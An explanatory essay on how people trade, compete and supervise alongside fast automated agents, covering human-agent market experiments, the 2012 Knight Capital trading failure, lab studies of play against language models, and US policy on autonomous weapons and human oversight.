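Records from real exchanges rarely show which trades were made by people. In *Evidencing the "Robot Phase Transition" in Human-agent Experimental Financial Markets*, Cartlidge and Cliff (2013) built a small market where they knew which trades were. They wanted to test a suggestion by the physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues that machines trade only with each other below a certain timescale, roughly that of human reactions.

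In March 2012, 24 students at the University of Bristol traded in groups of six, with three buyers and three sellers in each market. Each market also had six software agents, one matched to each student. Whenever a student received an order to buy or sell within a price limit, the matching agent received an identical one. Trading was anonymous and lasted ten minutes, and the students who made the most profit won iPads. All the agents used a published strategy that gives up some profit for a better chance of trading when the market seems to require it. The researchers set the agents to pause for 0.1, 1, 5 or 10 seconds between actions. They also varied the price at which supply and demand balanced, and gave out the orders in a fixed cycle in some markets and in random order in others.

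People and agents had the same orders and could not see whom they were trading with, so about half of all trades should have been between two people or two agents. The share was 47.5 per cent with the slowest agents, 53.5 per cent with agents that paused for five seconds and 54.2 per cent with agents that paused for one second. None of these differed reliably from half. The share rose to 58.5 per cent with agents that paused for only a tenth of a second, which would very rarely happen by chance.

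This looks like separation. Nobody in these markets could buy a faster program or quit, and machines did not replace any of the students. The share probably rose because, when a good offer appeared, another fast agent took it before any student could react, leaving the students to trade with whoever remained. The share would have risen even if the students had thought for as long as before. Someone who saw only the speed of trading might conclude that the students had sped up, when machines were doing more of the quick trades among themselves.

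The separation was also far from complete, since more than four trades in ten were still between a person and an agent. Cartlidge and Cliff were looking for a sharp threshold but found a gradual change, and they called the result inconclusive until someone replicates it. The slow agents were not always slow, because a new order or a completed trade activated them early.

It is less clear whether people earn less when they trade against faster agents. *Modelling complex financial markets using real-time human-agent trading experiments* (Cartlidge and Cliff, 2018) also reports seven usable markets from 2011. It compares each group's earnings with what the group would have earned if every trade had taken place at the price that balances supply and demand. People earned 96 per cent of this amount against agents with a ten-second pause, but only 91 per cent against agents with a pause of a tenth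 of a second. The agents earned about the same at either speed, so the fast agents did not gain the money the students lost. In the larger experiment of 2012, however, people earned between 97 and 98 per cent whatever the agents' speed. The researchers had meanwhile found a bug in the trading agents' code that affected their earlier work, so the later figures deserve more weight. Neither experiment gives much reason to think that fast agents greatly reduce slower people's earnings in a market where everyone keeps receiving new orders to fill.

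### What people in trading firms still decide

Automated firms now do more than half of the trading on the main American exchanges, typically without anyone approving individual trades. People decide which markets to enter, what the software may do, how much money it may risk and when to turn it off. In the recent dispute at Eurex over billionths of a second, the race was far too fast for any person, but people decided at an ordinary pace to complain and how the exchange would respond.

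Newer kinds of AI could take over some of them. In a 2024 survey of financial firms by the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, three-quarters were already using AI. About 55 per cent of the uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2 per cent were fully autonomous. These figures cover everything from fraud checks to customer service, and a program that sends a million orders counts the same as one that sorts e-mail. They also leave out much ordinary trading software, which is automated but isn't AI in the survey's sense. The survey is two years old, and AI agents have since become able to do far longer pieces of work on their own, including writing the kind of software that trading firms depend on.

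Cryptocurrency exchanges never had a trading floor, so there were no floor traders to retrain or push out. A few automated firms came to dominate arbitrage there too, which shows that this can happen without human traders switching to automation.

If people are left only to supervise the machines, much depends on whether they can do it, and in 2012 one of the largest American trading firms found that its supervisors could not.

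### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a market maker that handled about a tenth of trading in American listed shares. In the summer of 2012 it was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange scheme that would let firms offer small investors slightly better prices from 1 August. The fullest account of what followed is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

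Knight had to update its order router, a program that takes a customer's order, splits it into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges until it has filled the original. The router still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 programmers moved the code that counted how many shares had been bought or sold. After that, Power Peg would no longer stop once an order was filled, but nobody tested it again. The code for the new update reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on.

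Starting on 27 July, a technician copied the new code to the router's eight servers in stages but missed one. Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed.

At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system at Knight began sending staff e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them when they arrived.

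When trading began, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which sent order after order regardless of how many shares it had already traded. Senior staff almost immediately saw a large position building up in one of Knight's accounts, but that account collected trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the trades came from. Their monitoring screen did not show the limits for each account, raised no automatic alarm, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

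Knight left the problem mainly to its technology team, who tried to repair the system while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made things worse because those servers then ran Power Peg too. By the time Knight stopped the orders, about 45 minutes after the opening, 212 customer orders had turned into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had unintentionally bought some $3.5 billion of shares and sold short $3.15 billion. It lost over $460 million and later paid $12 million to settle the charges (SEC, 2013).

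Knight's staff were on the loop and had the authority to stop the system. Unlike a captain with nine seconds to act, they had enough time to turn it off. They had three-quarters of an hour, and the e-mails gave them another hour and a half. But they lacked information they could understand and a clear instruction about when to disconnect. The software's speed mattered because it made an ordinary delay in working out a fault enormously expensive.

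They also had a reason to hesitate. Cendrowski (2012) explained at the time, in *Why Knight won't be the only one*, that most fast traders can stop whenever they sense trouble, but market makers must stay in the market unless something serious goes wrong. Supervisors who cannot yet tell whether a fault is serious will find it hard to use that exception.

Competitive haste may explain part of the episode. *In Knight Capital fiasco, a flurry of rule changes* (Gandel, 2012) reported that regulators had approved the scheme only a month before it started, and that the New York exchange had made 35 changes to its trading rules that year and its rival Nasdaq 93. Experts told Gandel that even sophisticated firms were struggling to keep up. Henrico Dolfing (2019), a consultant who writes about failed projects, says Knight's chief executive insisted on joining because the firm would have lost customers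 by staying out, and calls the schedule reckless. Dolfing's account is weaker evidence, since it came years later and puts the regulator's approval in June instead of July.

Other facts suggest that haste was not the cause. The exchange had published the details the previous October, and Gandel also reported that, according to exchange officials, Knight had successfully tested the system earlier in the year. Rivals with the same deadline seem to have had no similar trouble. The faults in the old code dated from 2003 and 2005, and the SEC found that Knight's controls had been inadequate since at least July 2011. In October 2011 one of Knight's trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that fault without considering whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

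The SEC thought that a simple second check of the servers could have prevented the disaster. Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013) quotes Sidney Dekker, a researcher on human error, to argue that listing what people should have done does not explain why they acted as they did. The official account is limited in this way, since it shows that nobody made the check but not whether the technician was rushed, tired or just used to working alone. Haste may have played a part, but the evidence for long neglect is much stronger.

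Even if haste contributed, Knight was hurrying to keep its customers and income. The New York exchange had created the scheme partly to win back trading it had lost to firms like Knight. Nothing suggests that Knight cut back its checks because a rival's software decided faster, which is the pressure assumed in the argument.

A group of investors rescued Knight with $400 million, according to Henrico Dolfing, and in July 2013 it merged with Getco, another trading firm. Competition worked against a company that had lost control of its software, so it does not always favour the side with the least oversight. That happened because the loss was immediate and visible, and fell on Knight itself. In war, much of the harm from a mistaken attack falls on people outside the organisation that launched it, so competition may never correct that organisation in the same way.

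## How people change when they expect a machine opponent

Trading records show what a trader bought and sold, but seldom why. To find out whether people decide differently because their opponent is a machine, researchers have to change what people believe about the opponent and keep everything else the same. Economists have done this in laboratories, mostly with students playing for small sums.

### A machine that might be in the market

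*Bubbles in hybrid markets* (Farjam and Kirchkamp, 2015) reports the cleanest test, a laboratory experiment at the University of Jena in Germany. It used a type of market that economists have studied since 1988 because it reliably produces price bubbles. Six people trade an imaginary share for 15 one-minute rounds. After each round, every share pays its owner 0, 8, 28 or 60 units of play money with equal probability, an average of 24. After the last round, the share is worthless. It is therefore worth 15 × 24 = 360 units at the start and 24 less after each round, and participants can see a table of these values. Prices in such markets still tend to start too low, climb far above the true value and crash near the end.

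The researchers randomly divided participants into three groups of 72, each making up 12 markets. They told the first group that only people would trade in their market. They told the other two groups that an algorithm might be trading, but only the third group had one. The main comparison is between the first two groups, in which all the traders were human. The researchers included the third group only so that what they told the second group would be honest.

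People have different ideas of what a trading algorithm does, so the researchers first asked 12 pilot participants how they expected one to trade. They turned the answers into a word cloud, showed it to all three groups, and said they had programmed the algorithm to match.

An algorithm usually affects a market in two ways. Its trades move the price, and people may trade differently because they suspect it is there. Comparing a market that has an algorithm with an all-human one doesn't separate these effects. The Jena experiment instead compared two groups in which no algorithm traded. Both had seen the same description of an algorithm, so apart from chance, only the belief that one might be present could make their prices differ.

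The group that thought an algorithm possible traded at prices closer to the true value and had clearly smaller bubbles. The researchers estimated a 95 per cent probability that the difference between the groups was 15 to 44 per cent of the average mispricing. A fairly weak suspicion seems to have been enough, since only 13 of the 72 people in that group said afterwards they thought an algorithm had been active.

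The experiment also measured the time between trades, which is a more direct measure of whether people hurry when they expect a machine. Farjam and Kirchkamp found no clear difference, but their estimate ranged from about 16 seconds shorter to 8 seconds longer, so a substantial change in either direction is possible. The time between trades in a group of six also only roughly indicates how long any one person thought.

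Farjam and Kirchkamp could only speculate about why the bubbles shrank. People may get less excited when they think they are up against a computer, as studies of video games suggest, or they may expect an algorithm to be more rational than a person. An earlier experiment they describe, by Cheung, Hedegaard and Palan, supports the second explanation, although it did not involve machines. All the traders answered detailed questions about how the market worked, but only some were told that everyone else had answered them too. Bubbles were smaller among the traders who knew this. People who overpay for a share usually hope to sell it to someone more foolish, and they have less reason to try if the other traders seem competent. If this is what happened in Jena, the students used better judgement because they thought they might be trading against a machine.

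### Later and earlier attempts

Other researchers have had trouble finding the same effect. Grossklags and Schmidt (2006) had also worked in Jena, with 108 students in 18 markets of six. The students traded shares in five imaginary firms, and a bank would always buy or sell a bundle of one share in each firm for 100 units. If the five shares together cost less than 100 on the market, anyone could buy them separately and sell the bundle to the bank for a guaranteed profit. If they cost more, the reverse trade was profitable. An algorithm looked for these opportunities in 12 of the markets, and in six of those 12 the researchers told the students about the algorithm.

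Grossklags and Schmidt scored prices by how close they came to the true values, with 1 as a perfect score. Markets scored 0.82 without an algorithm, 0.75 with a secret one and 0.81 with an announced one. Knowing about the machine helped people to price shares better, but only enough to make up for the harm the machine had done. It did not noticeably change how much the students traded with each other, which was about 91 trades per market when the algorithm was secret and about 92 when it was announced. Farjam and Kirchkamp objected that only the students in the announced markets had heard anything about algorithms, so the improvement could have come from thinking about algorithms in general.

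Two later experiments did not reproduce the smaller bubbles. Jacob Leal and Hanaki (2018), in *Algorithmic Trading, What if It is Just an Illusion?*, told participants that they might face an algorithm of a kind that high-frequency traders use, either a market maker or one that misleads people by placing orders and then cancelling them. Participants who expected an algorithm made initial price forecasts that were further from the true value. They also placed their first orders later, which is the opposite of what the argument about machine competition predicts.

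Angerer, Neugebauer and Shachat (2023), in *Arbitrage bots in experimental asset markets*, studied markets of nine people trading two related shares. Bao, Nekrasova and colleagues, who surveyed this research in *Algorithmic trading in experimental markets with human traders*, report that prices were no different when participants heard that an algorithm might take part but none did. Unlike the other experimenters, Angerer and colleagues had not said what the algorithm would do. Bao and colleagues call the evidence mixed and think the way researchers describe the algorithm may matter. This seems likely, because participants in Jena pictured a competent trader, whereas some of Jacob Leal and Hanaki's participants expected the algorithm to cheat.

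### Giving people their own robots

The researchers controlled the algorithms in all these markets, but in *Humans in Charge of Trading Robots*, Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues (2024) let participants use trading robots themselves. The 137 participants, recruited at two Australian universities, traded the same bubble-prone kind of share in 17 markets. They could start a robot that kept an offer open at a chosen price, or one that waited for someone else's offer and accepted it if the price was good enough. They could also keep trading by hand.

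Four of the markets had no robots. In seven, people could start, stop and replace their robots whenever they liked. In three, once someone started a robot, it kept running until the end of the round. The last three had the same rule, plus a penalty for anyone who failed to start a robot within a set time.

The researchers expected robots to shrink the bubbles, because choosing a robot forces a person to work out a strategy in advance. But bubbles were about as large with robots as without them. On average, prices were 179 cents away from the true value in the manual markets, and 172, 209 and 161 cents away in the three kinds of robot market, differences small enough to be due to chance. Robots took part in between two-thirds and four-fifths of trades.

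Sudden price jumps and crashes were more common in the early rounds of the robot markets. Participants in one market kept stopping their robots and trying others, so they started 35 in the first round, although only five were running at any moment. The researchers think prices were unstable because nobody yet knew what strategies the others were using. Over all the rounds, only the markets with a penalty had significantly more jumps and crashes than the manual markets.

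The penalty markets come closest to the situation the argument describes, in which people delegate because they feel they have to. Asparouhova and colleagues suspected beforehand that the deadline would make people choose robots hastily. The result fits this, but it comes from only three markets, and the pressure came from the experimenters' rule, not a faster rival.

### The discipline of not intervening

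The paper on trading robots opens with advice from E. P. Chan, who writes about algorithmic trading, that "it is seldom a good idea to manually override a model", however treacherous the market looks. A trader who follows this advice has to learn not to intervene while a program loses money. Such a trader acts like a machine in the sense of following a rule fixed beforehand. The argument for doing so is that people panic, and that a strategy chosen calmly will usually beat one improvised in a crisis. This argument would hold just as well if every other trader were human, so refusing to intervene is not in itself a response to machine competitors.

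The participants showed little of this discipline. When they were allowed to stop their robots, they started about 11 per round and stopped about nine. Those who traded by hand alongside their robots earned more than the others. Trades that involved a manual order were less likely to be part of a sudden crash, though small manual orders that set off a trade made sudden price rises more likely.

These results do not show that intervening increases profits. Participants chose whether to combine the two methods, and the better traders may have been the ones who did. The robots were also crude, since each followed a price that its owner had picked minutes earlier. Chan's advice against overriding makes more sense for a model tested on years of data. Even then, the trader needs to distinguish a working model that is losing money that day from a broken one, which Knight Capital's staff could not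 do quickly enough in 2012. A rule against overriding means that traders don't have to judge each trade, but it makes judging whether the program still works more important.

### Games against language models

Markets make it hard to see what any one person believes about an opponent. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) used a simpler game in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*. Three players each chose a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever came closest to two-thirds of the average won £3. A player who expects the others to choose at random, averaging 50, should choose roughly 33 or a little lower. A player who expects the others to have worked that out should go lower still. If everyone reasons this way without limit, everyone chooses zero.

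In April 2024, 72 students played this game against other students and then against two language models, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2. Their average choice was 29 against people and 23 against the models, a difference that would arise by chance about four times in a thousand. Half of the students chose lower numbers against the models, by 18 points on average. Much of the change came from students who switched to zero, especially the one in six who had shown strong strategic reasoning in other tests. Those who chose zero said they expected the models to reason well and, more surprisingly, to cooperate.

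Both models chose 50. The students had greatly overestimated them, but this did not hurt their results, because any number below 50 beats two opponents who both choose 50. Every student played against people first, which weakens the experiment. By the time they played against the models, they had played several versions of the game and predicted other people's choices, so some may have chosen lower numbers because they had thought about the game for longer. The models are also long out of date, and people who have used newer ones may expect something different.

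The prisoner's dilemma more closely resembles rivals deciding whether to hold back. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), 234 people played it repeatedly, most of them against GPT-5.2. When they could not chat with the model, they cooperated 49 per cent of the time. A chat before the first round raised this to 84 per cent, and chatting before every round added less than one percentage point. People who could chat cooperated with the model at least as much as people who chatted with a human partner. No group played a human without chatting, so it is unclear whether 49 per cent was low because the opponent was a machine.

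People tended to reciprocate with a human partner, cooperating if the partner had cooperated and retaliating if not, but they tended to cooperate with the model whatever it did. A person who follows this fixed rule no longer has to watch what the other side is doing. However, the participants seem to have adopted it out of trust and under no time pressure. They lost little by following it because the model began by cooperating and rarely stopped first. They would lose a lot against a machine that had learned to take advantage of the rule.

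*People escalate against a competitor labelled human and hold back against one labelled an optimising machine* (2026) found that the label on an opponent can also make people less aggressive in competitive settings. Participants recruited online faced another person, an AI that imitated people, or an AI that played optimally. The researchers told some participants which of these they were facing, some only that it was "an AI", and some only that they had an opponent. This design separates the effect of the label from the effect of how the opponent plays. Holding back against a machine is hard to reconcile with the idea that people match a machine's aggression, though it would be a sensible response in a game of chicken.

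Few of these studies time people's decisions. *When Trust Collides* (2025) timed them in repeated prisoner's dilemmas and described the opponent as a human, a rule-based program or a language model. The description affected most measures of cooperation, and men and women differed notably in how long they took to decide. With only 30 participants, the study is too small to settle whether facing a machine makes people decide faster.

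### Believing in a machine and living with one

People may also change in response to what a machine does, whether or not they know it is a machine. In *Human-Algorithm Interaction*, Normann and Sternberg (2021) separated this effect from the effect of expecting a machine. They used a game in which three firms repeatedly chose a high or a low price. All three did well if they all kept prices high, but any one of them could gain by undercutting the others. In half the markets, an algorithm ran one firm. It started with the high price. After that, it always chose high if both rivals had done so in the previous round, half the time if one had, and never if neither had. Some participants knew whether an algorithm was present, and others knew only that there was a 50% chance of one.

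Prices were significantly higher in markets with the algorithm, but whether participants knew about it made no significant difference. Normann and Sternberg had expected people to trust an algorithm less, partly because of news about computers winning at chess and Go. Participants did seem to associate cooperation with humans, but this did not noticeably change how they competed. Over games of 20 rounds or more, they probably learned more from how an opponent behaved than from being told what it was. The algorithm itself caused some of the rise in prices, so the overall figure does not show how much the human participants changed. The firm that used the algorithm also earned less than its rivals, so automating does not always give a firm an advantage.

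All these people were responding to a machine, or to the idea of one, but this does not show that they came to resemble it. A student who chooses zero against a language model is predicting what the model will do, and that prediction may take more thought than an ordinary guess.

Feldman and Friedman (2008), in *Humans, Robots and Market Crashes*, found some evidence that people resemble the robots they trade with. They placed one or five people in markets with between 5 and 29 robots. The robots bought more of a risky share whenever that improved their expected results, and bought faster when the improvement was larger. On a measure of how closely traders followed this rule, a lone person among 29 robots scored 0.82, and the robots scored 0.99. When five people traded with five robots, the people scored 0.33 and the robots 0.64.

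The experiment does not establish that people behaved more like robots when robots surrounded them. The robots' own score fell in the smaller market too, and the experiment had no market made up only of people. People might also buy what seems profitable in any market, since it is an obvious strategy. They differed from the robots in earning less overall but doing better in the periods with the most crashes, which suggests that they still noticed things the robots' rule left out.

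Even when people really do come to decide more like machines, their judgement need not get worse. Strong chess and Go players now train with programs that can easily beat them. A player who adopts a program's unfamiliar opening has come to play more like a machine. The player's judgement has improved if they understand the opening well enough to handle a reply the program never showed, but not if they have only memorised the moves. Both kinds of player look the same until an unfamiliar position arises, so a test of judgement has to include unfamiliar cases. The same is true of an air-defence crew that has learned to agree with its software, because a drill made up of typical attacks would not show whether the crew could still recognise an airliner.

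Judgement could also weaken, regardless of speed, if people try less hard against a machine. Farjam and Kirchkamp cite several brain-imaging studies in which people put more effort into a game when they thought their opponent was human. An analyst who regards an attacker as "just a script" might likewise think less hard about the purpose of the attack. This differs from automation bias, which concerns a machine on one's own side.

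### From students to officers and analysts

The participants in these experiments had little to lose. They earned about €11 on average in Jena, about £17 in the number game, and up to 80 Australian dollars in the robot markets. An officer may lose a ship by waiting too long or kill a planeload of passengers by firing too early. Higher stakes could make people think harder or make them more eager to have a machine to blame, and the experiments don't show which is more likely.

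The participants' inexperience may be a bigger problem than their being students. Asparouhova and colleagues note that bubbles in this type of market also appear when business professionals take part, but shrink when the same group plays again. People's first reactions to a machine opponent may also fade with repetition. Officers and analysts rehearse, so what they do after the twentieth exercise matters more than what they do in the first. Their training could correct any mistaken ideas they have about the machine, or reinforce them.

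The experiments also leave out most of the pressures that are supposed to make people deliberate less. Students in the number game could think for as long as they liked. In the trading games, people who hesitated might miss a good price, but nobody had to act within seconds to avoid disaster. Cartlidge and Cliff came closer to these conditions by running markets with very fast agents, but they measured who traded with whom, not how long people thought. Students also decide for themselves, whereas a military crew follows doctrine and orders, so its pace may change regardless of what its members think about machines.

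The experiments are more useful as evidence about beliefs. People change their play according to what they think a machine is like, and they can be badly wrong, as the students were about two models that both chose 50. An officer probably learns about the enemy's software from briefings, manufacturers and the news, with far less chance to check the information, so the fear of a rival's AI that Lohn describes could be based on false beliefs.

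Researchers could also use the Jena design with professionals. They could give security analysts identical alerts, tell half the analysts that the intruder might be automated, and record how long each analyst took and how many false alarms and unusual attacks each identified correctly. If the analysts who expected a machine decided faster and made more mistakes on the unusual cases, this would be direct evidence that expecting a machine opponent worsens people's judgement. The experiments with students have so far found no clear sign of either change.

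## Weapons that act without a fresh decision

Armed forces let machines open fire decades before the current wave of AI, mainly to stop missiles. The crews of these weapons have seconds to act, and people may die if they act wrongly or too late. Laboratory experiments leave out these pressures.

### Switching a ship to automatic

A sea-skimming missile stays below a ship's horizon until it is roughly 27 kilometres away. At the speed of sound it covers that distance in about 80 seconds, and at three times the speed of sound in under 30. In that time the crew has to detect it, identify it and hit it at a safe distance. If several missiles arrive together, the crew has less time for each.

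Navies responded with weapons that crews can switch between manual and automatic control. The US Navy has used Phalanx, a radar-guided gun for last-ditch defence, since 1980. Horowitz (2025) explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that an operator normally controls the gun directly but can turn on an automatic mode when more threats approach than a person can track.

Aegis, the system that controls the longer-range missiles on American cruisers and destroyers, has several levels of automation. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre describes a setting in which a person directs each engagement, others in which the software prepares the shot but a person must approve it, and a last one, Auto-Special, in which the ship fires by itself at anything that meets certain criteria. The crew sets the criteria in advance, such as an object's speed and direction, and can stop the firing with a switch.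 A captain who turns on Auto-Special therefore decides about a type of threat rather than a particular object on the radar.

By 2015 at least 30 countries had defences with automatic modes that people supervise. These are the most widespread example of people delegating decisions to machines for speed. They only partly fit the argument about automated rivals, because only the missile is fast, and defenders have to meet a deadline rather than keep outpacing a rival. Once a ship can reliably destroy a missile in time, the pressure to automate eases until the attacker buys faster missiles or fires more at once.

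### The Patriot and the *Vincennes*

The American Patriot system defends troops and cities against aircraft and missiles. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a raid, killing both men aboard. The British board of inquiry found that Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, because its flight path met criteria broad enough to cover many kinds of missile. The device that should have identified the jet as friendly was probably not working, and the battery lacked communications equipment that would have shown its crew the wider air picture. The crew thought a missile was heading for them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They had trained to react quickly and to trust the system, but had little practice at recognising false alarms.

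Ten days later, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of an American F/A-18 fighter. In Scharre's account, the crew's equipment showed a ballistic missile that did not exist, and an officer told the crew to get the launchers ready. Nobody ordered a launch, but the system was in automatic mode and fired once the launchers were ready. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that Patriot's operation had been largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust its software. The board wanted operators to have more control.

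In July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off and flew towards it. Aegis, the ship's combat software, correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but some of the crew wrongly reported that it was descending, as an attacking fighter might. The captain believed them and fired, killing 290 people. The captain of a nearby American frigate later wrote that he had followed the same aircraft and judged it harmless.

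A rule that a person must approve every shot would not have saved the Tornado or the airliner, because people decided to fire at both. It might have saved the F/A-18, although a crew that believed a ballistic missile was coming could well have approved that shot too. The crew that fired at the Tornado had the authority to refuse, but they had little time and poor information, so their approval was close to a formality. The *Vincennes* crew had nearly four minutes and the correct altitude on their own equipment, but they misread the altitude under stress.

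Neither Iraq nor Iran was an automated adversary. Fear of a fast attack was enough to rush both crews, and the Patriot crew's training added to the problem by rewarding speed and trust in the system. Since people can make fatal mistakes this quickly against opponents who decide at human speed, we could not conclude from a similar mistake alone in a future war that a rival's automation had caused it.

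### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rule on these weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets with no further action by its operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. The directive requires both kinds to allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

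Horowitz, the political scientist who studies why militaries adopt innovations, worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive. He points out that it doesn't contain the words "human in the loop", although many officials believe it requires one. Nor does it ban any type of autonomous weapon. Horowitz gives the example of a future air-to-air missile that recognises enemy aircraft with AI. A commander authorises the use of force, a pilot launches the missile, and the missile then finds its own target and can't be called back. Horowitz counts this as human judgement because an accountable person made an informed decision before the launch.

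Unless an exemption applies, an autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before troops receive it. The officials check, among other things, that the weapon has passed realistic tests, that lawyers have reviewed it and that trained operators can understand its controls. If the weapon cannot finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended, it must stop or get further input from an operator. Continuing the attack therefore requires a new human decision when the earlier one no longer fits the circumstances.

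The exemptions cover automatic defences such as Phalanx, provided an operator supervises them, they fire at objects and not people, and they protect ships, bases or deployed drones. For ships and bases with people on them, the exemption applies to "time-critical or saturation attacks". This is the only place where the directive allows a lighter procedure because of speed in combat. It cites the speed and number of incoming weapons and does not mention how the enemy makes decisions. The directive does not cover cyber weapons, where the case for acting at machine speed may be stronger.

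The directive does not say what makes a level of judgement "appropriate". According to Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances. There is a good case for this, since a rule requiring at least a minute's thought would make Phalanx useless and still be far too lax for a raid that officers had a week to plan. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping the ambiguity when it revised the text. Scharre, who led the team that wrote the original, noted in an annotated version for CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, that changing this wording would have been very significant.

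Effective oversight needs time, information and authority. The directive requires clear displays, which give operators information, and procedures for switching functions off, which give them authority. It sets no minimum time for operators to act, so allowing them two seconds to read the display and switch a function off could meet its wording if a commander thought that appropriate.

Tan describes a harder problem with the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon. Suppose a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular formation of tanks that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt for single tanks nearby, it is unclear whether they are still attacking targets that a person selected. The directive does not settle how far software may extend a human decision that is out of date.

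Outsiders can't easily check how the reviews work. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. That could mean that nobody had proposed a weapon that qualified, or that officials had waived the requirement, which the directive lets the Deputy Secretary of Defense do "in cases of urgent military need". DefenseScoop (2023) reported that the Pentagon would not comment on the review of any particular weapon.

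On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, this puts the directive on a fixed cycle for the first time. As of early December, the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 wording remains the best public guide. A Senate committee has also voted to write the review process into law.

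Trump's order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), gives rivals' automation as a reason. It says competitors use AI and autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight" and that earlier administrations slowed American adoption. It also promises "rigorous oversight" and requires systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor them and take corrective action. A weapon that someone watches and can correct afterwards would satisfy that definition. The order therefore requires at most a human on the loop, although it leaves the directive's stricter provisions for the Pentagon to revise.

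### The speed that "wins"

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth signed the Pentagon's six-page AI strategy, which contains the bluntest official statement in favour of speed. According to the strategy, the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). The passage, headed "Speed Wins", describes military AI as a race for the foreseeable future.

Hegseth does not define "alignment", which AI researchers use to mean how well a system's behaviour matches what people intend. If he meant that, he was accepting AI that sometimes does the wrong thing. In a memo to hundreds of offices, the word could also mean agreement among them. Either way, he was accepting more errors in return for speed, but the sentence does not authorise weapons that fire without approval.

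Most of the memo's demands for speed concern buying, updating and learning to use software. Hegseth wants soldiers to have new commercial AI models within 30 days of their public release, and he wants feedback from field experiments "within days not years". One of seven showcase projects aims to turn intelligence about an enemy's technology into weapons in hours. The department's AI office must measure "deployment velocity and operational cycle-time" for all seven projects, and senior officials see the results every month. Deployment velocity is presumably how quickly a product reaches its users. The memo doesn't specify whether "operational cycle-time" means how quickly a unit improves its software or how quickly it finds and attacks a target.

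Another showcase project, Agent Network, does concern combat decisions. It is meant to develop AI agents that manage battles and support decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Supporting a decision is different from making it, but if an agent prepares each step, the commander has little left to do except approve.

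The memo also creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth lists testing, certification and permission to run new software among the possible "blockers". Directive 3000.09 is department policy, not statute, so the board could arguably waive its senior review. But the directive reserves that waiver for the Deputy Secretary, and the memo doesn't mention the directive, so the board's power over autonomous weapons is uncertain. Congress could settle this by passing the Senate committee's text.

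Faster procurement can reduce human judgement over the use of autonomous weapons. If a rifle arrives early, an officer can still take as long as before to decide whether to fire it. With an autonomous weapon, much of the human judgement goes into design, testing and review, because no person will judge each target later. If officials cut a year of testing to a month, they may remove some of the only deliberation that the weapon will get. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that the Pentagon wanted to cut the budget of its independent testing office by two-thirds, while a Senate committee wanted to make that office responsible for checking autonomous weapons. These cuts could remove waste or judgement, depending on which work the testers stop doing.

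The memo gives rivalry as a reason to hurry but says little about what rivals have automated. It mentions staying ahead of "AI-enabled adversaries" and updating software faster than the enemy can adapt, but it names no country and does not claim that any has handed combat decisions to machines. It attributes the pace of the race to commercial innovation in America. The memo also applies to office work, and in it Hegseth threatens to reconsider funding for exercises that make no meaningful use of AI. A unit that automates because of this memo is obeying a command, even if fear of a rival partly inspired it.

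A later document may come closer to the argument. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine that gives AI a larger role, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in Amoussou's *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (2026). Under the current rules, people initiate actions. The doctrine reportedly describes a possible future in which AI initiates them under human control. It also reportedly states that the speed of war and adversaries' success with AI may require fully autonomous systems, which would make combat speed and a rival's automation the stated reasons. But these details come from Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), a Russian state outlet's Chinese-language retelling of Western press reports about internal documents, so the exact wording deserves little weight. A spokesperson for the Joint Chiefs of Staff attributed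 the revision to years of study and lessons from many situations.

### A command for autonomous warfare

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, the highest peacetime rank. He presented it as a response to advances in drone warfare and AI-enabled targeting (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command is meant to speed up the adoption of drones and robots by all the armed services, and each service will set up its own branch of it (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

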